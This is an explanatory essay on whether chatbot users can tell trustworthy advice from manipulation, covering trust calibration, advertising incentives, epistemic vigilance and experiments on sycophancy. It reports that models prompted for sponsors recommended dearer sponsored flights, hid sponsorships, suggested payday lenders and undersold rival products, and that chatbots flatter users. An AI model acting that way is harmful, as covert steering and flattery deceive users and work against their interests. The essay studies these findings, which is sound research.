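# Whether users can tell when a chatbot is trustworthy, and why subtle manipulation goes unnoticed

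## Trust, trustworthiness and manipulation in conversations with chatbots

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. The best-known chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models, which learn to produce text by training on vast amounts of it. People ask them about symptoms, contracts, flights and quarrels with relatives, and often act on the answers. OpenAI reported in *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* (October 2026) that more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week.

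A chatbot's advice can fail users by being wrong, or by serving the company that built the chatbot or an operator (a business that deploys it to customers under its own instructions) instead of them. Experiments can partly answer whether users notice these failures. But different experiments use the same few terms for different things, so the meanings of those terms need to be distinguished first.

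### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude, which *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes as a willingness to be vulnerable based on positive expectations of how another will act. Reliance is the act of following advice or adopting an answer, and people can easily rely on a chatbot without trusting it. A student who thinks poorly of chatbots may still paste in an answer because, as Ibrahim and colleagues note, people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. They use "overreliance" only for accepting a wrong output or handing over a decision that the user should have kept.

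Trustworthiness, by contrast, is a property of the chatbot. A chatbot is trustworthy on some matter if a person would do well to rely on it there, which requires both competence and aims that do not conflict with the person's own. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995) makes a similar division. It lists ability, benevolence and integrity as the grounds on which people trust one another at work, and the last two concern what a person is trying to do.

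Users can judge a chatbot's competence well and still misjudge whether it serves their interests, or the reverse. Ibrahim and colleagues recall the lawyers who filed a court brief with six citations to cases that a language model had invented. The lawyers were wrong about the model's competence, though nobody had made it work against them. Suppose, instead, that a traveller checks every departure time a booking assistant gives her and finds them all correct. She has good evidence that the assistant gives accurate times, but none about whether the booking company earns a commission on the flight at the top of the list.

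### Calibrated trust and discrimination

The usual standard for how much to trust a system comes from a model that the engineers John Lee and Katrina See published in 2004. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) applies it to chatbots. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds that level, while undertrust falls below it and leads users to ignore good advice. In terms of probability, a user is calibrated if about 70% of the answers in which she has 70% confidence are right.

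A user can be well calibrated and still be unable to tell which of a chatbot's answers are right. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. A user who gives every answer 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but her confidence doesn't help her decide which answers to act on. She would follow 30 mistakes if she acted on every answer, and about 21 if she acted on 70 answers chosen at random.

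A second user follows 90% of the 70 right answers and 20% of the 30 wrong ones, so 63 of the 69 answers he acts on, or 91%, are correct. He has discrimination, the ability to tell good advice from bad case by case. A researcher who counted only how often people took the advice could not distinguish him from someone who follows seven in ten answers at random, because both follow about 70. He can still be poorly calibrated. If he feels certain of every answer he follows, he is overconfident, since about one in eleven of them is wrong.

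Average accuracy also doesn't show where the errors fall. A shopping assistant might give sound advice on 95 questions in 100 and bad advice on the five that earn its owner a commission. A user who is 95% confident in every answer is calibrated, but she is still misled whenever the owner stands to profit. Discrimination, the ability to tell good answers from bad ones, is therefore what protects users when a chatbot's aims are in doubt.

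When people say how much they trust a chatbot, they also take into account how much a mistake would matter. Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models produce. One participant reported complete trust where an error would be harmless, and 70 to 80% trust where the answer had to be correct. It is sensible to require more confidence before acting when the stakes are higher, but odd to lower one's estimate of the chatbot's reliability. A chatbot does not become less accurate because more depends on the answer, unless the high-stakes questions also happen to be harder.

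### What counts as manipulation

Suppose a booking assistant's operator wants travellers to choose a certain airline. The assistant might truthfully point out that the airline's fare includes a suitcase. It might list that airline first. It might falsely claim that the rival flight is full. Or it might dwell on how dreadful it would be to miss a sister's wedding, to get a traveller to pay for a flight no more punctual than the others. All four are steering, which means moving a user towards an outcome that someone else has chosen, but only some are manipulation.

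*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, usefully distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation, nudging and coercion. Rational persuasion gives facts and reasons, is open about its goal, and succeeds only if the evidence holds up to the listener's scrutiny, as in the suitcase example. Manipulation bypasses the listener's capacity to reason, either by exploiting a bias or weakness or by misrepresenting the facts. The study treats deception, which deliberately causes a false belief, as a special case of manipulation, so the invented full flight and the wedding are both manipulation. Nudging changes how the options are arranged but leaves all of them open, as the order of the list does. Coercion closes options off.

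Two philosophical accounts of manipulation disagree about whether it must be hidden. In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. On their account, a manipulated person, unlike someone who faces an argument or a threat, does not know what is influencing her and could not easily find out by reflecting on it. Robert Noggle denies that concealment is necessary. He argues that a manipulator causes what he calls a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or a fear out of proportion to its object, and can do this openly. The standard example is the guilt trip, whose target often sees exactly what is going on and still gives in.

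This disagreement affects which users count as manipulated. If manipulation must be hidden, a user who learns what a chatbot is doing is no longer being manipulated. On Noggle's view, she may recognize the flattery and still be manipulated by it. The guilt trip seems to me the strongest case in this literature, and perhaps a decisive one, against making secrecy part of the definition. It is better to say that manipulation typically hides its aim.

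The pressing case of unintended influence is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users and flatter them even when the users are wrong. Chatbots can learn this without any engineer wanting it. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, however, include intention in their definition of manipulation, and Noggle argued in *Manipulative Actions* (1996) that the intent of the person acting is what makes an influence manipulative. On a strict reading of both accounts, learned sycophancy is a product defect rather than manipulation, at least until a company notices that it keeps customers coming back and decides to leave it in. Michael Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* (2022) instead defines manipulation by the manipulator's indifference to whether the influence works by showing the other person good reasons. A training process that rewards whatever users like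 fits that description rather well.

Akbulut and colleagues use the stricter definition, which requires the influence to be deliberate, but their experiments are more permissive. In one condition they gave a model a covert goal and told it to use specific manipulative techniques. In another they gave it the covert goal but told it not to deceive. They counted manipulative cues in both, so they recorded manipulation that nobody had explicitly requested. They also distinguish harm in the process, which is the bypassing of a person's judgement whatever the result, from harm in the outcome. Across studies with 10,101 participants, the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much people changed their beliefs or behaviour.

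### Where a chatbot's incentives come from

Several things can bias a chatbot's answers in somebody's favour. The goal of benefiting that party is a hidden incentive if the user has not been told about it.

One source of subtle manipulation is the way chatbots are trained. Developers show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. They then train a second model to predict those preferences, and adjust the chatbot until its answers score highly. The score reflects how good an answer seems to the people rating it, who may never learn whether it was true or helpful. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, this process rewards agreement. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had become blatantly sycophantic. The company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

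A second source is the system prompt, the instructions that an operator gives a chatbot before the conversation starts and that users usually do not see. Most of these instructions are harmless, such as to answer briefly or to discuss only cookery. But an operator can also instruct the chatbot to favour certain products, and the start of the conversation will look the same to the user.

Chatbot advertising grew from a plan into a substantial business during 2026. OpenAI began its trial in the United States on 9 February, for logged-in adults on the free plan and on Go, its cheapest subscription. *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) states that ads are labelled and separate from the answer, that they do not influence it, and that advertisers do not see conversations. The system chooses ads based on the topic of the conversation, past chats and past responses to ads, and keeps them away from sensitive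 subjects such as health and politics. Users can avoid ads by paying for a higher plan or accepting fewer free messages a day.

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that its advertising revenue was running at $1 billion a year by the end of August. By 21 October, OpenAI counted more than 100,000 advertisers and 89 countries. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives 83 countries, and 20,000 advertisers as recently as late August.

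Google is some way behind. It has tested advertisements in AI Mode, the conversational part of its search engine, and in December 2026 it was recruiting an engineering director to develop them for the Gemini app. According to *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (Horne, 2026), the job involves using several messages from a conversation to match users with advertisements. Google later made the job title less explicit but did not change the description of the work.

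OpenAI's separation of advertisements from answers is a real safeguard if it holds, because it keeps sponsors out of the text that users take for advice. But it does not remove the incentive. OpenAI reports that most campaigns now use bidding by the click or by results, so the company gains when a conversation leads somewhere profitable. In September 2026, in *Reimagining advertising with AI*, OpenAI announced a test of Sponsored Agents, in which a user who clicks on an advertisement can start a conversation with an agent that a business sponsors. This new format strains the separation because, although the user has first clicked on a labelled advertisement, the sponsor's agent then gives the answers.

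OpenAI also reported in March that the trial had made no difference to its measures of consumer trust. That is good news about how users feel, but it is not evidence about whether the chatbot is trustworthy, since users who could not detect a bias in the answers would report the same trust with or without one.

A company that earns money from each advertisement has a reason to prolong conversations, and a chatbot tuned to prolong them may please or provoke users when it should simply finish. OpenAI states in its published principles that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. The blogger Manton Reece (2026) quoted that promise in January and doubted that it would last, arguing that a business that makes money from advertisements finds it hard not to optimise for more of them. He based this prediction on the company's incentives and not on data, but outsiders have no easy way to check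 whether OpenAI is keeping its promise.

### When the user's interest and the company's conflict

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how 23 models from seven families behave when given an incentive to serve a sponsor. They used the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which a cooperative speaker is truthful, relevant and clear and gives as much information as the listener needs. From this account they derived seven situations in which serving a sponsor means breaking one of those norms.

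Most of the tests concerned flights. The system prompt stated that the model's company earned a commission from certain airlines, and included a suggestion, not a firm order, to prioritize their flights. The sponsored ticket cost nearly twice as much as an otherwise comparable one. Each combination of model, reasoning setting and customer type ran 100 times, with the sponsoring airlines drawn at random so that brand preference could not explain the result. The last two situations used a mathematics problem and a request for help with money troubles.

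| Situation | Choice that favours the company | How often models made it |
|---|---|---|
| Two similar flights, one sponsored and far dearer | Recommend the dearer one | Grok 4.1 Fast 83%, Qwen 3 Next 70%, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37%, Claude 4.5 Opus 28% |
| The user asks to book an unsponsored flight | Bring up the sponsored one | Grok 4.1 Fast 100%, GPT-5.1 88% |
| The model describes both flights | Present the sponsored one more favourably | Grok 4.1 Fast 96%, Qwen 3 Next 66%, Claude 4.5 Opus 0 to 4% |
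| The model has brought up a sponsored flight | Leave out the sponsorship | Average 65%; Claude 4.5 Opus 98%, GPT-5.1 89% |
| The sponsored flight has a drawback, its price | Leave out the price | Average 21%; GPT-3.5 92%, Qwen 3 Next 24% |
| The user wants a mathematics problem solved | Also promote a paid study service | Grok 4.1 Fast 47%, Claude 4.5 Opus 25%, GPT-5.1 0% |
| The user is in financial trouble | Suggest a payday lender | Over 60% for every model tested except Claude 4.5 Opus, at 0 to 1% |

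In the first situation, 18 of the 23 models recommended the dearer flight more than half the time. They did so more often to customers whose circumstances suggested wealth (64%) than to those who seemed poor (49%). To see what drove the choice, Wu and colleagues varied the customer's funds and the rate of commission, and fitted this formula to the recommendations:

P(sponsored) = σ( α + β · (c₁ − c₂)/w + γ · r · c₂ )

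Here c₁ is the price of the ordinary ticket, c₂ is the price of the sponsored one, w is the customer's wealth, r is the commission rate, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. α is a model's baseline inclination towards the sponsor, β is the weight it gives to the customer's extra expense, and γ is the weight it gives to the company's income. For most models the baseline inclination was moderate to high. Most also responded to the customer's wealth, and less consistently to the commission. Simply being asked to favour the sponsor was enough to sway these models, and they were hardly calculating the company's profits. However, when a model already recommends the sponsor nearly every time, a higher commission has little room to show an effect.

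Telling a model to act only for the customer reduced its recommendations of the sponsored flight in many cases, but seldom eliminated them. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsored flight more often when given this instruction, frequently above 90% of the time.

The most telling result for users in Wu and colleagues' study is that models that brought up the sponsored flight failed to mention the sponsorship about two times in three. The study found no false statement about price, duration or stopovers in any response to a user who had asked for a particular flight, so a traveller who checked those facts would have been right to think the assistant competent. Good conduct in one respect also did not predict good conduct in another, since Claude 4.5 Opus almost never promoted the sponsored flight but was among the models most likely not to mention the sponsorship.

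These figures describe models that were prompted to favour a sponsor, as a travel or shopping site might do with its assistant. OpenAI, by contrast, says that sponsors' messages in ChatGPT stay outside the answer. The customers in the tests were scripted, so the results show how the models behave but not whether a person would notice. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer versions may behave differently. Larger models treated users better in the Claude and Gemini families but worse in the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families, so users cannot assume that what they learned from one chatbot applies to another.

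### Four positions

Writers disagree about what users can be expected to do about manipulation by chatbots. Some think people can judge chatbots by checking and questioning what they say, much as they would with human advisers. Others reply that nobody can tell from the conversation itself whether a chatbot is steering it. A third group thinks users could judge well enough if somebody told them the right things, above all what the chatbot's operator has set it up to achieve. Still others conclude that the companies that build and deploy chatbots should protect users without relying on users' judgement at all.

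## The view that people can judge a chatbot as they judge other advisers

Some people think users can judge a chatbot with the skills they use to judge other advisers. People have always depended on what others tell them, and some of those others were mistaken or lying. On this view, that experience has made people fairly good at deciding whom to believe. Someone can hold this view without thinking that chatbots are reliable.

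### Epistemic vigilance

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) named these skills in *Epistemic Vigilance*, which describes them as mental habits that protect listeners against misinformation. Their argument is partly evolutionary. A speaker gains when her words have the effect she wants, whether or not they are true, but a listener gains only by learning something true and useful. If listeners believed everything, speakers would exploit them until listening no longer benefited them. Since people still talk and listen constantly, Sperber and colleagues infer that listeners place their trust well enough for both sides to benefit on average.

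People can be vigilant and still trust others a great deal. Sperber and colleagues compare this to walking down a crowded street. Walkers trust one another not to collide, but they also keep track of each other's paths, mostly without noticing, and pay closer attention when somebody behaves oddly.

Listeners check both the source and the message. A good source must be competent and also benevolent, meaning that she wants to share what she knows. Her benevolence can vary with the occasion. Joan may give good advice about Japanese prints except when she is selling one. The message must fit what the listener already believes. Suppose a man thinks that Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells him that Gil is 22. Medical training takes too long for both to be true, so he has to doubt either Lucy or his belief that Gil is a doctor. This check takes little effort, because understanding a sentence already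 brings related beliefs to mind.

Children develop these habits early. In the experiments that Sperber and colleagues review, infants of 16 months noticed when someone used a familiar word for the wrong thing. Three-year-olds preferred informants who were kind and who had been right before, and four-year-olds could predict that a dishonest informant would say something false.

Some well-known experiments by Daniel Gilbert's group suggest otherwise. They showed people statements about the meaning of Hopi words, each followed by a signal that it was true or false. People distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true, as if belief came first and doubt took extra effort. But participants had no reason to care what a Hopi word meant. The effect disappeared when Hasson, Simmons and Todorov used statements whose falsity would matter, such as that Patrick is a good father.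 Sperber and colleagues also ask how people who believed by default would know when to become critical, unless they had been monitoring all along. The same question applies to truth-default theory, which holds that people presume honesty until something prompts suspicion.

People are bad at spotting liars from their manner. Even trained observers do badly, including when the liars are three years old. But this view doesn't require that skill. If listeners are hard to fool, it must be because they consider what a speaker knows and stands to gain, and whether the message makes sense.

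### Why mass persuasion mostly fails

Hugo Mercier, who helped to write *Epistemic Vigilance*, has since used its theory to dispute the belief that people defer too readily. In *How Gullible Are We?*, Mercier (2017) traces that belief from ancient Greece through Marxism to modern social psychology, and argues that the experimental evidence contradicts it. His book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) adds historical evidence that leaflets and automated calls have almost no net effect on presidential elections, and that Nazi propaganda largely failed to make Germans like the Nazis. Mercier thinks people more often err by rejecting something true, such as the safety of a vaccine, than by accepting something false. The false ideas that do spread tend to be ones that people already find intuitive, or that they say they believe but do not act on.

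Mercier argues that advertising's influence on shoppers does not show that they are gullible. Many brands of toothpaste or milk are practically identical, so a shopper loses nothing by choosing the one with the pleasant advertisement, though the company may gain a lot. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* accepts that such shoppers are not gullible but adds that their responsiveness leaves them open to manipulation. Mercier's argument also applies only to products that really are alike, so it does not cover the flights in Wu and colleagues' tests, which differed greatly in price.

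Recent work on political persuasion by chatbots gives Mercier some support. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) describes two survey experiments in which chatbots persuaded voters about as well as traditional campaign methods did. Chatbots cost an estimated $48 to $75 per voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods, but the traditional methods were easier to use on a large scale.

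LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) reports that chatbots were most persuasive when they packed their arguments with information. People who ask for reasons and respond to them are behaving as the theory of vigilance predicts, and Stafford (2025), in *Language models are persuasive*, calls this persuasiveness a good thing. But the most persuasive arguments tended to be the least accurate. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) also found that people are not inherently less susceptible to a misleading chatbot than to an informative one. People can insist on evidence and still accept invented evidence about subjects they know nothing about.

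Mercier's historical cases also differ from a conversation with a chatbot in that nobody asked for the leaflet or the automated call. A person who consults a chatbot wants a question answered, and if she objects to the answer, the chatbot can respond to that objection.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

People who cannot check a piece of advice may still be able to judge whether the adviser is trustworthy. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls attempts to settle an expert question for oneself extremely unpromising, because experts' training gives them such an advantage. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a novice who hears two experts disagree could reasonably decide which to trust without becoming an expert. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties, the experts' interests and biases,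 and their track records.

A novice can use experts' arguments to judge between them even when she cannot follow every step. If one expert answers every objection and the other does not, the first probably knows more. Chatbot users are well placed to apply this test because they can ask for reasons and raise objections for as long as they like. They can also get the second expert that Goldman's problem requires by pasting one chatbot's argument into another. But they have to ignore style, because chatbots reply quickly and smoothly on every subject, whether the answer is right or wrong. Goldman warned that such replies are a poor sign of knowledge, since a well-coached witness can produce them too.

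Agreement is worth less than it seems, and Goldman used probability to show why. Let H be some claim, and let X and Y be the events that a first and a second adviser endorse it. The strength of their combined evidence is the ratio

P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [ P(X | H) / P(X | not H) ] · [ P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not H) ]

The first bracket is the evidence from one adviser alone, and the second is what the other adviser adds. Suppose a user starts at even odds, and each adviser endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. One endorsement raises her confidence to 80%. If the advisers judge independently, two endorsements raise it to about 94%. But if the second adviser repeats nine in ten of the first one's endorsements, whether true or false, the second bracket is 0.9/0.9, or 1, so her confidence should stay at 80%. Goldman's example is a guru with devoted followers, whose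 number adds no evidence.

Asking the same chatbot again is a weak check, because the second answer comes from the same model as the first. Asking a rival company's chatbot is better, but companies train their models on much of the same public text, so two models can share a mistake. A user learns more from a source that got its information another way, such as a pharmacist or an airline's own timetable.

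Third-party appraisals of human experts include degrees and licences, which rest on the judgement of people who already know the field. Chatbot users can instead read published test results and reviews, which are useful guides to a model's general competence. Users learn much less from them about a particular shop's assistant, because it may run on a highly rated model but follow a system prompt that no reviewer has seen.

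Goldman thought that an expert's interests were often among the easier things for a novice to discover. To show why they matter, he cited published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those paid for by drug companies. A reader who knows who funded a study can allow for the funder's interest. Chatbot users can find out in general terms how a company makes its money, and ChatGPT labels its advertisements. But users usually cannot find out whether an operator has told its assistant to favour one airline, and Wu and colleagues' tests suggest that the assistant often won't mention it.

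Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence. He points out that novices who cannot judge an answer when it is given can still score it if it becomes easy to check later. Hardly anyone can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether it happens. Users can score a chatbot in this way when it suggests a repair, a recipe or a piece of code. They cannot easily do so when it recommends a career or a pension, because the result comes decades later or never becomes clear, and the company may have replaced the model by then. A good record, like the booking assistant's accurate departure times, is also evidence only of competence.

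Goldman called his conclusion "a cause for neither elation nor gloom". Users are better placed to judge a chatbot's competence than to detect a hidden incentive, because they can get arguments, test results and some track records, while the operator holds most of the evidence that would reveal such an incentive.

### How people use human advisers

Goldman described what novices could reasonably do, but psychologists have studied how people actually respond to advice, using a setup called the judge-adviser system. A participant, the judge, has to answer a question and receives advice from someone else. The researchers then measure how far the advice moves the judge's answer.

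Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) summarize this research in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* People rely more on advisers who have been accurate in the past and on those whose confidence matches their accuracy. In some experiments, people adjusted to an adviser's quality without being told which answers were right. This can happen when the adviser is much less accurate than they are. Someone who roughly knows when the telephone came into use will notice that an adviser who dates it to 1650 is wrong, and will trust the adviser's next answer less.

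People also weigh an adviser's motives, and *Under the Influence* (2026) cites evidence that an optimal Bayesian model best describes how they do so. In effect, listeners consider whether the adviser would have said the same thing even if it were false. An estate agent's praise is weak evidence that a house is good, because she would praise nearly any house, so the ratio in Goldman's formula is close to 1. *Under the Influence* also mentions that listeners are not vigilant towards speakers who anticipate and exploit these inferences.

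So people do respond sensibly to human advisers, at least in the laboratory. But most of the advisers in these experiments could give only a number or a choice between two options, so they could not argue, flatter or explain away a mistake. People also need to know something about the subject to adjust how much they rely on an adviser without feedback, and they often consult a chatbot because they don't. In Jones and colleagues' own experiments with chatbots, people learned to rely more on helpful models than on unhelpful ones only when they received feedback.

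### An experiment with sycophantic advice

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for the optimists' view. In March 2026, the researchers recruited 1,510 Americans online and gave each of them ten decisions from a set of 30. The set came from earlier work by other economists, so the researchers could not pick problems to suit a result. Some decisions had right answers, such as estimating a tax bill, while others depended on preference or conscience, such as choosing how much of $3 to send to a stranger.

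Participants first stated which way they were leaning. They then made about a third of the decisions without help. Before making the others, they talked for about three minutes with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. Each chat opened with a prewritten message, which they could edit, that included their leaning.

The ordinary version of the chatbot was plainly sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the participant's leaning, and it tended to agree and flatter in all 30 settings. If people took this at face value, those who leaned towards a high number and those who leaned towards a low one should have ended up further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann tested this with the equation

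choice = α + β₀ · U + β₁ · T · U + β₂ · T · D + ε

U is 1 for participants who leaned up, D is 1 for those who leaned down, and T is 1 for those who talked to the chatbot; each is 0 otherwise. α is the average unaided choice of those who leaned down, β₀ is the gap between the two groups without a chatbot, and ε is the error term. β₁ and β₂ are the chatbot's effects on those who leaned up and those who leaned down, so its effect on the gap is β₁ − β₂. In standard deviations of unaided choices, β₁ was −0.113 and β₂ was 0.103. Both groups moved away from their first leanings, and the gap shrank by 0.216, about a fifth of the unaided gap of 1.03.

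The estimates pointed the same way in 25 of the 30 settings. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% wrongly predicted that the chatbot would widen the gap. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that these predictions may have been more pessimistic because the survey asked about sycophancy first.

Participants were still susceptible to flattery. In another condition, the system prompt told the chatbot to help people feel confident in their leaning, and the share of considerations supporting that leaning rose to 77%. The gap was then about the same as with no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and correct for it, so only an unusual amount distorts their choices. Participants who used AI at least weekly moved further from their first leanings than the others did, which is consistent with this explanation. However, frequent users may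 also be better at getting useful information out of a chatbot.

The advice also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on problems with a right answer. Participants became more confident too, including on questions of preference, where nobody can tell whether the extra confidence was justified.

Conlon and Schwardmann also sent their opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, and every one raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. This bears on Goldman's point about agreement, because a user who tells two chatbots what she hopes to do, and hears from both that it is a good idea, has learned less than she may think. She would learn more by hiding her preference, or by telling the second chatbot that she is leaning the other way.

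However, Cheng and co-authors (2025) found that talking to sycophantic chatbots made people more convinced that they were right in a quarrel and less willing to repair it. Participants also trusted these chatbots more and rated their answers more highly. The two sets of results are compatible. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the quarrel experiments compared sycophantic chatbots with a chatbot set up to resist the user, not with having no chatbot. They also accept that flattery may do more harm when a person's identity or pride is involved.

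Moreover, the bias that participants seem to have corrected for is common to chatbots, and frequent users have met it many times. No sponsor was trying to sell participants anything. To correct for a commission in the same way, a traveller would have to suspect it existed and know which airline was paying it.

### Whether vigilance works on chatbots

The main objection is that vigilance evolved for human speakers. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) directs this objection at Mercier by name. The paper accepts that he is right about human communication, but only because the signs listeners rely on there are tied to real facts about the speaker. A confident person stakes her reputation, has interests that others can weigh, and faces consequences over time if she keeps being wrong. Training on readers' preferences gives a chatbot the same confident manner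 without those stakes, interests or consequences. The paper therefore argues that people's vigilance still works, but the signs it depends on are no longer reliable.

*The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (2026) proposes that the same optimization that makes chatbots useful may give them features that bypass vigilance. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) adds that users cannot see how a model reaches its answers, and that an agreeable tone may lower their guard. Chatbots also lack ordinary human limits. People would be suspicious, or at least curious, if someone talked fluently about tax law, kidney disease and Portuguese grammar in one afternoon, but they expect this of a chatbot. A chatbot also does not stammer or tire when defending a falsehood.

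People are poor at reading those signs of strain, so losing them probably matters less than it seems. The loss of reputation and visible motives is more serious, because Sperber and colleagues themselves argue that a listener needs to know whether a speaker is benevolent as well as competent.

Defenders can reply that users compare answers, warn their friends and read the news. For example, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in the Fortune article *Sycophantic AI tells users they're right 49% more than humans do*, reported that chatbots take users' side even when other people think the users are wrong. The companies also have reputations to lose, even if their programs do not, and OpenAI withdrew its most flattering version of GPT-4o within days. Sperber and colleagues (2010) made a similar argument about Google's search engine. People had little idea how it ranked pages, but they adopted it because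 it had worked for them, and they could still be critical of the pages it found.

This reply is partly right, but Sperber and colleagues also describe its limits. Vigilance works best face to face. Across a whole population, people often accept a reputation because others do, without anyone having checked it. Sperber and colleagues argue that institutions such as courts and scientific journals can do better, because they organize the checking of evidence and let people with opposing views criticize it. Such checking works well for faults that many users encounter, like sycophancy, which researchers can measure and journalists can report. An instruction in one travel site's system prompt is much harder to catch, because it may affect only a few answers and each customer sees only her own conversation.

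## The view that steering cannot be seen from inside one conversation

A second group of writers thinks that even careful users fail to detect steering because they lack information. A steered answer can be true, relevant and polite. It differs from an honest one in what the chatbot left out and in how often it gives other people the same advice, and a user can see neither. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, add that even professional auditors struggle without access to a system's objectives and logs.

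### Steering without false statements

Suppose a woman asks a shop's chatbot to recommend headphones. It names a brand, mentions the thirty-hour battery, and adds that some buyers find the main rival heavy. All of this is true. The chatbot is steering her if it would have left out the comment about weight had the rival been paying the shop, but she has no way to find that out.

Researchers can detect steering because they can change the sponsor. Wu and colleagues chose the sponsoring airlines at random in their flight tests, so an impartial assistant would have presented the sponsored flight as the better one at most half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so 96% of the time. A traveller reading any one of those answers would have seen only some praise for an airline.

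Salvi and colleagues observed the same thing with real customers. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book using either a search engine or a chatbot, after secretly marking a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Chatbots instructed to promote those books seldom made outright false claims. They praised nearly all the sponsored books lavishly and undersold the others, attaching caveats to unsponsored books 55 percentage points more often than to sponsored ones and giving them flat, perfunctory descriptions 42 points more often. These two habits predicted the choice of a sponsored book better than any kind of praise did, but they may not have caused it, because the experiment didn't control which tactics the models used. A reader who learns that a novel starts slowly has little reason to suspect a sponsor, since many novels do. Salvi and colleagues could see the pattern because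 they knew which books were sponsored and had all the transcripts.

Software that reads only the conversation may not do much better. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people discussed everyday problems with GPT-4o, which in some conditions had a hidden incentive. The researchers then scored the transcripts with methods from four earlier projects on detecting manipulation and persuasion. Of the nine scores, only a general rating of persuasiveness was significantly correlated with how far people's beliefs moved, and that correlation was weak (0.137). This supports the argument only in part, because the researchers did not test whether the scores could pick out the conversations with a hidden incentive.

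### Five equally good brands

A calculation with assumed numbers shows how little a user can learn from one conversation. Suppose five brands of headphones are equally good. An honest chatbot recommends each of them 20% of the time, while a steered one recommends its sponsor's brand 60% of the time and the other four 10% each. A user thinks there is a 5% chance that her chatbot is steered, or odds of 1 to 19. By Bayes' rule, she should multiply those odds by the probability of what she saw if the chatbot is steered, divided by the probability of seeing the same thing if it is honest.

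The chatbot recommends brand A. If she has no idea who the sponsor might be, each brand is equally likely to be paying, and so

P(A | steered) = 1/5 · 0.6 + 4/5 · 0.1 = 0.20

P(A | honest) = 0.20

The ratio is 1, so her estimate stays at 5%. She has learned nothing about steering, and being more careful would not have helped.

Suppose she suspects the right company and assigns the 5% to steering towards brand A in particular. The ratio is 0.6/0.2, or 3, which makes the odds 3 to 19 and the probability 3/22, about 14%. She should still think the chatbot is far more likely to be honest.

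An auditor with the same suspicion looks at 20 separate conversations and finds that the chatbot recommended brand A in 12 of them. Each of those 12 multiplies the odds by 3, and each of the other eight multiplies them by 0.4/0.8, or one half:

3¹² · (1/2)⁸ = 531,441 / 256 ≈ 2,076

The odds are now 2,076 to 19, or a probability of about 99%. An auditor who had no brand in mind would have to spread the initial 5% over five possible sponsors, but would still reach about 96%.

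The auditor needs more conversations but no special expertise, so a user could do the same by asking her question again in new conversations. If she suspected the chatbot of steering her toward brand A and it recommended A three times in a row, she could be 59% confident that she was right. Follow-up questions in the same conversation provide much less evidence, because the chatbot's first answer becomes part of the input for the next one. But hardly anyone will hold 20 conversations about a pair of headphones.

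The user's half of the calculation requires only that she cannot tell the brands apart. It comes out the same if the sponsor's headphones are the worst of the five, or if the product is a pension with high charges that she does not know how to compare. Mercier's argument about toothpaste, that a user loses nothing if the brands are equally good, does not cover these cases.

### How a conversation differs from a page with marked advertisements

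On a page of search results, a paid listing has its own space. Readers can scroll past it or install software to block it, although many people fail to recognize advertisements even there. In a steered conversation, advice and promotion share the same sentences. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) cites US Federal Trade Commission policy, under which promotional messages are deceptive if consumers cannot identify them as advertising and take them to be impartial. This rule is hard to apply to the headphones. A label could go beside the recommended brand, but there is nowhere to put one on a caveat that the assistant attached only to the rival, or on a drawback it never mentioned. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) argues that accuracy alone is an inadequate standard for chatbots because an answer can serve a commercial purpose without containing an error.

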